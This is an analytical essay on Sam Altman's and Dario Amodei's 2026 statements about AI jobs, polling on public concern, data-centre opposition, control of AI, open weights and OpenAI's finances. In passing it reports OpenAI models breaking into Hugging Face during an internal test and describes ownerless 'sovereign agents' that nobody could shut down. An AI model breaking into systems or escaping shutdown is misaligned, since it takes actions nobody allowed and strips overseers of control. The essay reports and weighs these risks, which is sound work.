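Altman overstated the jobs forecast much more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Altman left out "entry-level white-collar" and kept only the shortest period, one year. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so Amodei's forecast would mean roughly another six to 16 people out of work for every hundred in the workforce, compared with nearly 50 in Altman's version.

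Amodei had also allowed for slow adoption. Fortune (2026) reported that when he repeated the forecast in January 2026, he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. He expected only half of those entry-level jobs to go because he thought this ability would take a while to spread through society. He had separated capability from adoption seven months before Altman did so with Senra, but his forecast was still frightening.

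Amodei has been less consistent about what will happen to workers. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In May 2026, Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people can do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June, he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported no significant effect on the American labour market and said he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

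Amodei's forecast can't be proved wrong until May 2030, but its fastest version already has been. The public also heard the two leading companies disagree. In the week of May 2026 when Altman said he had been wrong about entry-level jobs, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace labour "at very large scale", as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports. Someone who followed both men could reasonably conclude that the industry didn't know whether AI would displace many workers.

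### Altman's own warnings

Altman's early warnings were at least as frightening. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence", he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a system could destroy humanity without hating people, if it needed the resources they use for some other goal, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He said survival "may not be possible", and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that dangerous AI was certainly far off.

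In June 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark was partly a joke, as was his version of what his rivals say. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, took the remark as a sign of real concern, since Altman also said he had just invested in a company doing safety research.

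On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who signed it. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, but it is unlikely to have reassured readers more than Amodei's 25%.

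In April 2026, hours after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Casey Newton replied in Platformer that Altman and other AI chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in frightening terms, and that the public had begun to believe them. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but readers can easily check the public statements he cites.

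Altman has not settled on a gentler message since the Senra interview. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in early October he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits.

### When opinion changed

Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life since 2021. The table pairs each survey's results, from *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, with events that might have influenced them.

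| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | New since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT, released two weeks earlier |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4; Hinton's departure from Google; the extinction statement |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Resignations over safety at OpenAI |
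| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Amodei's jobs forecast |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Amodei's 25%; opposition to data centres; layoffs linked to AI |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and about two-thirds of it came from people who had previously felt equally concerned and excited. Amodei gave both of his figures two years later, so neither can have caused that rise. Between June 2025 and June 2026, when both figures were circulating, concern rose by two points, which is within sampling error.

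If any warnings caused the jump, they were the ones people heard in early 2023, including the statement Altman signed. But in those same months, millions of people first used a chatbot, and newspapers ran many stories about students cheating with chatbots and chatbots making up facts. Pew's annual question can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the chatbots themselves.

The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and now campaigns against AI would give the same answer in both years. Other polls suggest that feelings have hardened. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Gallup found nearly half of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up sharply in a year, and that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of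 gains.

Americans have also grown more worried about work. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, TechSpot (2026) reported. This result fits Altman's complaint best, because Amodei made his jobs forecast between the two surveys. But a long run of layoffs also came between them, and nearly two-thirds of Americans already expected fewer jobs before his forecast.

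### Data centres, bills and layoffs

The clearest change in public opinion in 2026 was growing opposition to data centres. Until then, Americans had been split about evenly three ways on them. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that majority opposition emerged in February and March. By May, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates.

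Amodei had published a long essay in January saying that "humanity needs to wake up", so the timing alone doesn't rule out his warnings as a cause of the backlash. The worry about electricity is better evidence of other causes, because it has nothing to do with extinction. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* lists other problems that people can notice without hearing any warning, such as constant low-frequency vibration near data centers and tax breaks that leave less money for local services. AI companies are also buying so many memory chips that other electronics cost more. Apple has raised the price of some MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%.

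Newton argues in the same column that a main reason for the opposition is fear that AI will take or change people's jobs. If so, people oppose data centres partly because they oppose AI, and a data centre is something they can act against. A resident who has read Amodei's forecast and also worries about the electricity bill might mention only the bill to a pollster.

Employers have added to the fear about jobs. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in the spring of 2026 while planning at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI. Axios reported that Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Lütke's company, Shopify, had linked restructuring to AI. Some of these explanations may be convenient, since investors are more likely to reward a company for using AI than for having hired too many people. But whether or not the explanation is true, a layoff notice that mentions AI is a more direct message than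 a forecast in an interview.

People also worry about surveillance and inequality, according to Gizmodo, and Axios says parents and caregivers feared in 2025 that chatbot companions could encourage suicide. These reports don't show which worry matters most, because the polls ask about them separately. Pew's latest survey ended before the Hugging Face breach became public in July, so it can't show how that incident affected opinion.

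### Do warnings change people's minds?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people or accounts saw the post within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about a million in two days.

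Lichtenberg argues that the difference lay mostly in the audience, which was already angry about data centres. If so, Altman's explanation is partly backwards, because the hostility made the warning spread. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. View counts are a poor measure of belief, since people also share posts they think are ridiculous.

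Experiments provide more direct evidence, but on a narrower question. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about immediate harms.

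So warnings can frighten people, as Altman assumed. But a reaction to a few headlines in an online survey may fade within days, and people can worry more about catastrophe without turning against AI in general. It hasn't been proven that years of warnings caused the backlash.

### Amodei's reply

On 15 August, eight days before the Senra interview came out, Amodei replied to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of helping to drive the backlash with his warnings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*. Amodei denied that his messages had been disproportionately negative and pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good AI could do.

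He attributed the hostility to "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that went back decades. He rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

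Long-standing distrust explains why people might doubt an AI company's promises, but not why concern rose by 14 points in less than a year. His remedy is also less certain than it sounds. In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that drug companies constantly produce new treatments and are still among the least trusted businesses. She said that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and how they share the gains.

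Amodei and Altman agree that the public has seen too little benefit from AI. Altman wants the field to explain the benefits better, while Amodei thinks people will believe in them when they see them. Altman had already tried explaining them in a Financial Times article around the start of July. He wrote about cures and abundance, and Newton imagined readers asking, "what benefits?"

### Should companies warn people anyway?

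Gioino argues that saying less about risk is better for business. By the 1930s, airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, and then a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. An aviation security expert told her that the industry stopped using the word "safe" in advertising after that. She thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. One of its television advertisements, which Altman said he had thought was satire, showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI.

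This is a good argument against the advertisement, but airlines never stopped telling passengers about danger. They moved the information into legally required safety briefings, and accident investigators publish what went wrong. Similarly, putting AI warnings into test results and incident reports would keep the public informed without showing tombstones in advertisements.

Amodei defends his warnings on grounds of honesty. In 2025 he told Axios that the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that a warning would leave workers a little better off. A student choosing between accounting and nursing can use even an uncertain forecast about entry-level office jobs. In his August post, he added that honesty about risk was probably no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).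 He offered no evidence for this claim about trust, but his main argument for honesty doesn't depend on it.

In the published quotations, Altman called the 25% frightening and said the field had explained the benefits badly, but he did not say the number was wrong. If the people building AI believe there is a substantial chance of disaster, the public needs to know that more than it needs a better account of the benefits. But honesty also requires precision, because "half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years" easily becomes "half of all jobs next year". A speaker who knows this should repeat the limits every time.

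Some critics doubt that the warnings are honest. Axios reported that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a blunder or as "fear marketing" before Anthropic's share listing. In their view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Gioino says that engineers, business customers and investors take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, so the warnings may help it sell AI to companies while frightening everyone else. But a warning can benefit a company and still be sincere. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and his estimate is close to those of people with AI to sell.

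### Does the hostility slow adoption?

So far, dislike of AI has not stopped people using it. A Quinnipiac poll found that more than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use keeps rising. ChatGPT was still gaining users quickly in the autumn when Coxon's post spread. Distrust is more likely to make people reluctant to delegate tasks to AI, where mistakes do more harm.

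The backlash may do more to delay AI by limiting the supply of computing power. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. The number of organised groups opposing such projects doubled to 833. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction, which both had earlier welcomed.

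Companies may build some of those projects later or elsewhere, and Americans often fight new buildings of any kind near their homes. But a shortage of computing power had already kept Dots from most of OpenAI's customers for two months. If local opposition to data centres lasts, some people who want to use agents could have to wait for them.

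## Who should control AI's future, according to Altman and his critics?

Altman thinks the public should control AI's future, not any single company, model or person. He mainly proposes giving as many people as possible access to powerful AI. That could spread the benefits widely, but it wouldn't give anyone outside OpenAI a say in what the company builds, and he has been much vaguer about how the public would get that say. His policies are also closer to those of his rival Dario Amodei than his "dear peasants" speech suggests. Many listeners thought the speech was mocking Amodei.

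### Two fears in tension

Altman told Senra that he has two worries about AI. One is loss of control, in which AI becomes so powerful that nobody can guarantee people will be able to direct or stop it. The other is concentration of power in one company, model or person. According to The Next Web, he called both outcomes anti-human and said the worries were slightly in tension.

The risks of concentrated power and misuse are in tension because an obvious remedy for either makes the other worse. If three careful laboratories hold all the powerful AI, inspectors can watch them and a terrorist can't download a model, but the people who run those laboratories become enormously powerful. If everybody has the AI, no laboratory can dominate, but somebody may use it to design a virus or release an agent that nobody can shut down.

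Altman said some people are so nervous about AI's risks that they conclude "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He thinks people can end up using this argument to "justify a lot of power seeking behavior".

This is a good reason to ask who would supervise anyone who wants control of AI for the sake of safety, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Terrorism, for example, is a real threat even though governments have used it to justify surveillance of their own citizens.

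People who fear concentrated power can use that fear to justify seeking power themselves. In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, then a backer, that the organisation's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They helped build OpenAI partly to stop another company from controlling AGI, and it became one of the few companies that might control it.

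### The "dear peasants" speech

Altman said some people in the field effectively offer cheap goods and a cure for every disease in return for people's autonomy and influence over the future. A few people would have huge wealth and power, while everyone else would get "a pretty good everything". He twice called his own version of this sales pitch a caricature.

He then acted it out. "Dear peasants," he began, "we will bequeath upon you these gifts". The gifts were a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment, but the peasants had to stop complaining and let the givers make all the decisions. The longer quotation in The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* ends with "just trust us, we'll be better than dictators".

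Altman didn't name anyone. The Next Web reports that Business Insider thought he meant Amodei, and SiliconANGLE called the remarks "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to him. TechRadar and The New World drew the same conclusion a little more cautiously. The guess is reasonable because Altman made a similar complaint in October while explaining how OpenAI and Anthropic differ.

The New World interprets the speech as a response to Amodei's August post about public trust, but the post doesn't fit the speech well, because Amodei advised against promising a cancer cure to win people over.

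### What Amodei has written

Amodei shares much of Altman's worry about concentrated power. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he listed those who might use AI to seize power. The Chinese government came first, followed by other governments and then AI companies, which he admitted was awkward for the head of one to say. He wrote that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny, because they run huge data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. That description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because far more people use ChatGPT than Claude.

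The January essay proposes starting with laws that require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices, then adding stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows. This would give governments more power over laboratories, including its author's own. In September 2026 he also asked the industry to improve models more slowly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman backed him the same day.

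Amodei's views on access come closest to the caricature. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy. A country outside the coalition would receive a cure for cancer on terms it had no part in setting. But Amodei wanted elected governments to lead, with the aim of spreading democracy. He did not propose that a laboratory make the decisions or that citizens give up their vote.

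The table compares the two men's policies, using their companies' positions where those are clearer.

| Question | Altman and OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the most advanced models | Tests and limits | Disclosure laws, with stricter rules if needed |
| Licences for models one or two generations behind | Against | Proposed rules don't cover them |
| Open-weight models | Two, released in 2025; the best models are closed | None |
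| Chip exports | Against controls meant to benefit only Americans | For tighter controls |
| AI governing people | Against | Against |

Altman and his critics differ most clearly over chips. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes how Altman presented the AI race in July as one between democracies and authoritarians, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. In October, Altman argued that blocking hardware won't solve the long-term problem because anyone can send a model's weights over the internet, according to a digest on 虎嗅网 of his Politico interview.

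TechRadar says Altman believes governments should not regulate AI, but this paraphrase doesn't fit his other statements. In May 2023 he asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke those licences. In the Politico interview he still wanted tests and limits for the most advanced models. He objected to licences for models a generation or two behind, though he expected some bad things to happen if they were left unlicensed.

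Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that its proposed rules apply only to the most advanced models, so the two companies seem to agree about older ones. Altman's broader point that safety rules can concentrate power is still a good one. If a compulsory test costs $50 million, OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for it but a university can't, so the rule leaves fewer organisations in control, even if nobody intended that. But his exemption for older models has a weakness, because a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. If this year's best model can help somebody break into a hospital's computers, it can still do so in two years, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

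### Release, watch and correct

Altman's alternative to keeping AI in a few hands is iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model before it is perfect, watches how it fails, corrects it, and uses what it learns to build the next one. He told Senra that OpenAI had made more progress on safety than its critics expected because it released products to real users. A Chinese transcript of the interview, published on 凤凰网, introduces him as rejecting the labels "accelerationist" and "safety camp" in favour of improving safety through real-world use.

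The method works well for failures that are common, visible and cheap to repair. If ChatGPT gives bad advice about a tax form, thousands of people may run into the mistake in the first week, and OpenAI can fix it. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose that one user in ten million would try to make a dangerous virus. The chance that an early release to a million people includes at least one of them is

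$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}\approx 0.095$$

or slightly less than 10%. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users there would be about 120. The early release would probably look perfectly safe, and the correction would come after the disaster. Testers who pretend to be attackers can find some of these dangers earlier, and Altman supports such tests.

Iterative deployment also doesn't cover failures that happen before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there were no customers to report a problem.

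Altman doesn't claim that companies can prevent all misuse. At an April forum, recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he said that someone would eventually use a model to develop a pathogen, and that the world would need ways to detect it and treat people quickly. To protect against hacking, he wants companies to give new models to trusted defenders first. His example was a power plant whose software nobody has understood for 20 years.

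The outcome then depends on how quickly the defenders can act. Suppose OpenAI gives the plant a new model three months before the public gets it, and a model that anyone can download matches it three months after the public release. The plant has six months to repair its software before criminals have an equally good model that no company can switch off. If the repair takes a year, the plant is exposed for six months. The inertia that Altman is grateful for slows defenders as well as customers, which lengthens this exposure.

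### Open weights

Anybody can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. It is the most complete answer to concentrated power, since its maker can't withdraw it, raise its price or read its users' messages. For the same reasons, it is the hardest kind of model to control. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the maker can publish a better version but can't take back the copies people already have.

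SiliconANGLE reports that in July 2026 Anthropic refused to endorse open-weight models, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argued that American developers should release more of them or lose customers to Chinese ones. TechRadar contrasted OpenAI's "liberty-based open models" with Anthropic's closed ones. That contrast is misleading because OpenAI has released only two recent open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and keeps its most powerful models closed.

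Iterative deployment gives OpenAI a good reason to keep its models' weights, because the company can reliably correct a model only while it holds them. Altman's method of preventing loss of control therefore requires OpenAI to keep a lot of power over the model. His compromise, in which many people use the AI and a few companies can change it, does not resolve the tension he described to Senra.

### Access is not ownership

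Speakers at the April forum distinguished two meanings of "democratizing" AI and said both were important. One was shared access, so that everyone can use enough AI to improve their lives. The other was "a voice in where it's all going to go". ChatGPT provides a lot of access but very little voice. OpenAI gave users no vote when it closed its video app Sora and its web browser Atlas.

The speakers also argued that a shortage of computing capacity would concentrate power, because the richest people and companies would keep bidding up the price. They thought building many more data centres would therefore make access more equal. They are probably right about price, but their argument doesn't cover who owns the data centres. A plan to build as many as possible also suits OpenAI's business.

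The New World found an awkward precedent for the "dear peasants" speech on Altman's own blog. In 2025 he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might "figure out how to cure cancer" or provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. He was promising the same kind of benefits as the pitch he now mocks, but he did not ask readers to give up their say over the future. The post is better evidence that he has also used the promise of curing cancer to sell AI than that he wants to rule anyone.

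OpenAI's size is a more serious objection, because Altman warns about power concentrating in one company while he runs one that 1.2 billion people use each week. But he told the G20 innovation summit in September, "We do not want to be the only company," according to Axios. In October he told Politico that letting one laboratory hold the technology and share out the gains would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

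He also rejects the idea of a single dominant AI. His October interview with John Collison of the payments company Stripe was titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). In April, he had explained some of his reasoning, saying that early thinking about AI safety assumed there would be very few AIs and that all would be well if those few behaved. He now expects many AIs and thinks this is "more stable, but more complex", with society building up layers of defence.

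Having many AIs is safer than having one only if they fail in different ways. If a million businesses rely on agents that run on the same OpenAI model, one hidden flaw could affect them all at once. Competition between companies with different models would help more than adding copies of the same model.

In a memo published in early September, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described how having many AIs could go wrong. The memo is about "sovereign agents" that have no human owner. Their weights would not be in any one place where a person could "pull the plug". Spreading AI widely enough to prevent a monopoly could also make such agents harder to stop.

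### The November argument about free will

In November the argument turned to whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide disclosed in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Ball told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people in AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

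Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that month that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on judgements derived from human values.

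These remarks don't show that Amodei wants to surrender free will. His remark about research was a prediction, his remark about weapons was conditional, and the essay presented the economy it described as one possibility. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI. Still, he clearly wants AI to make some decisions that people make now, including some that lives depend on.

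Amodei responded the day the article appeared. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

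His distinction is sensible, but an AI given enough separate tasks can end up governing. Suppose a welfare office lets an AI decide one disability claim, and later lets it decide all of them. Each decision is a task, and parliament still writes the law. But if no official understands how the AI applies that law, the AI has a great deal of power over claimants, and nobody voted to give it that power. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar on a larger scale, where people no longer understand the finance, politics or science around them.

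Altman says much the same as Amodei about AI in government. He told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". At a New York Times conference in November, he called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also rejected a handover.

Amodei was unimpressed by this agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei.

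The criticism of Altman is partly fair. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its dots now need less supervision than its agent did in 2025. But OpenAI still requires people to approve each purchase, so human control is an actual feature of the product. Anthropic is automating its own work just as eagerly, and said in September that Claude was writing more than 90% of its code. Amodei at least named a specific limit people may need to set, on using AI to build more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

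### Who could stop OpenAI?

For people to be "deeply in control", someone outside the company needs to know what it is building and have the power to stop it. The public also needs a way to replace that person. In the published quotations from the Senra interview, Altman doesn't name an institution that could do this, though he has suggested several elsewhere.

The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have kept a model off the market and would have answered to elected politicians. His October position leaves room for such an agency if it covers only the most advanced models. In April he wrote that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies" was an important condition, Platformer reported. At the Security Council, he asked for international oversight.

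OpenAI's most detailed proposals are in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper that Mother Jones (2026) covered in April. At the forum about it, speakers discussed a shared database of AI accidents and near misses, like the one airlines use, a role for workers in deciding how employers use AI, taxes on AI's work, and giving people a share in its profits. A database would help outsiders see problems and a share in the profits would spread the money, but neither would let the public stop a launch.

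Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, went further at the forum. He said private companies with "very minimal governance" couldn't handle all of this and governments move too slowly, so the world may need new institutions between a company board and a regulator. He admitted he was "spitballing" and didn't think the idea was in the paper.

In September Altman promised outside testers the same access that OpenAI's staff have. Outsiders could learn much more as a result, but a tester who finds a serious flaw still has to persuade OpenAI to act on it.

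OpenAI's history shows that formal power isn't always enough. In November 2023 its board used its legal right to remove Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered him a job, and he was back within days. A public agency that tried to halt a popular model would face similar pressure, and it would also have to answer to the people who use the product every day.

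## What was OpenAI's business position, and does it explain what Altman said?

In August 2026 OpenAI was growing quickly, spending far more than it earned and preparing to sell shares to the public. That explains why Altman would want a slow transition to sound welcome, but not why he would admit that adoption was slow, since OpenAI's plans depend on very fast growth. He had also been saying similar things since early in the year. He probably meant the remark, though he put it in a way that suited the company.

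### OpenAI in August 2026

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Its operating loss, which includes the cost of paying staff in shares, widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was therefore $21.6 billion, slightly more than the $20.9 billion that RTTNews reports for all of 2025. Quartz gives a much larger net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion, but that figure includes a one-time accounting charge.

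OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff at a meeting on 20 August that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if its business kept growing fast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June. It had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, so it could choose when to list. Friar's slides showed that the run rate had grown 35% since the end of June, and CNBC reported that it had passed $40 billion. Senra released his interview three days after the meeting.

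A run rate of $40 billion is consistent with a quarter of $6.7 billion, or $27 billion a year, because revenue was growing quickly. If the run rate had risen 35% to reach $40 billion, it was about $30 billion at the start of July, and by the end of September it was about $50 billion. An average of $40 billion over those three months gives $10 billion of revenue, which is what OpenAI later reported for the third quarter, so the growth Friar described was real.

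Corporate customers had become more cautious about spending on AI, and some had moved work to cheaper Chinese models, so OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models. Brad Lightcap, a longtime executive, announced that he was leaving, and two days later Denise Dresser left after eight months as chief revenue officer. Fidji Simo, whom some had seen as a possible successor to Altman, had given up her product role in July to focus on her health. Greg Brockman told CNBC that this much turnover was not "actually that atypical".

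OpenAI had also closed its video app, Sora, by late July. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) quotes Altman as saying Sora "would have been super successful" and reports that OpenAI cut it to free computing power for coding. OpenAI closed its separate web browser, Atlas, too. The desktop app it released in July includes a browser.

### The computing power it has promised to buy

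*OpenAI* (2026), a report by the research firm Sacra, lists OpenAI cloud contracts worth $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and about $300 billion with Oracle. The Oracle contract starts in 2027 and lasts roughly five years. Its average of $60 billion a year is more than OpenAI's run rate at the end of September 2026.

In February OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). It had earlier spoken of more than $1.4 trillion in commitments "in the coming years". The earlier figure had no end date, so it's unclear how much of the difference was a real reduction.

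OpenAI can't pay for all this from sales. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, and that the money it raised in March could run out by 2028. Its suppliers are also at financial risk. Nvidia guarantees the lease on a data-centre campus in Ohio valued at more than $100 billion, so it may have to pay if OpenAI's customers are slow to spend.

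### Anthropic's larger revenue

Anthropic's quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter. The table combines figures from The Next Web's reports, Fortune (2026), Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
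|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's operating result | −9.3 | −12.3 | About −13.5 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.5 to 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's operating result | Not given | +1.0 | −0.6 |

OpenAI told investors it had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. That figure excludes pay in shares, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion, so the loss in the table includes it. The adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter.

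OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI reports $70, although each company is left with $70.

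This caused confusion in the autumn. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, and in October that it was $50 billion. Mills's sources said the higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion would bring it from $10 billion to $14 billion, still $3 billion less than Anthropic's. This adjustment is rough, since partner sales may be a different share of revenue in each quarter. It suggests that Anthropic was ahead, but by less than half the reported gap.

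Anthropic listed its shares in November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97. In September, Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, citing concerns about AI safety.

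### What a year's delay would cost

In February OpenAI forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. Suppose that it starts from August's run rate of $40 billion and grows by the same percentage every year. With steady growth, a year's revenue is close to the run rate in the middle of that year, so OpenAI has about 3.9 years to get there. It needs annual growth of

$$\left(\frac{280}{40}\right)^{1/3.9}-1\approx 0.65$$

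or 65%. Now suppose that customers change their habits a year later than planned, and every later sale moves back by a year. In 2030 OpenAI would earn what it had expected to earn in 2029, which is $280 billion divided by 1.65, or about $170 billion. It would be $110 billion short.

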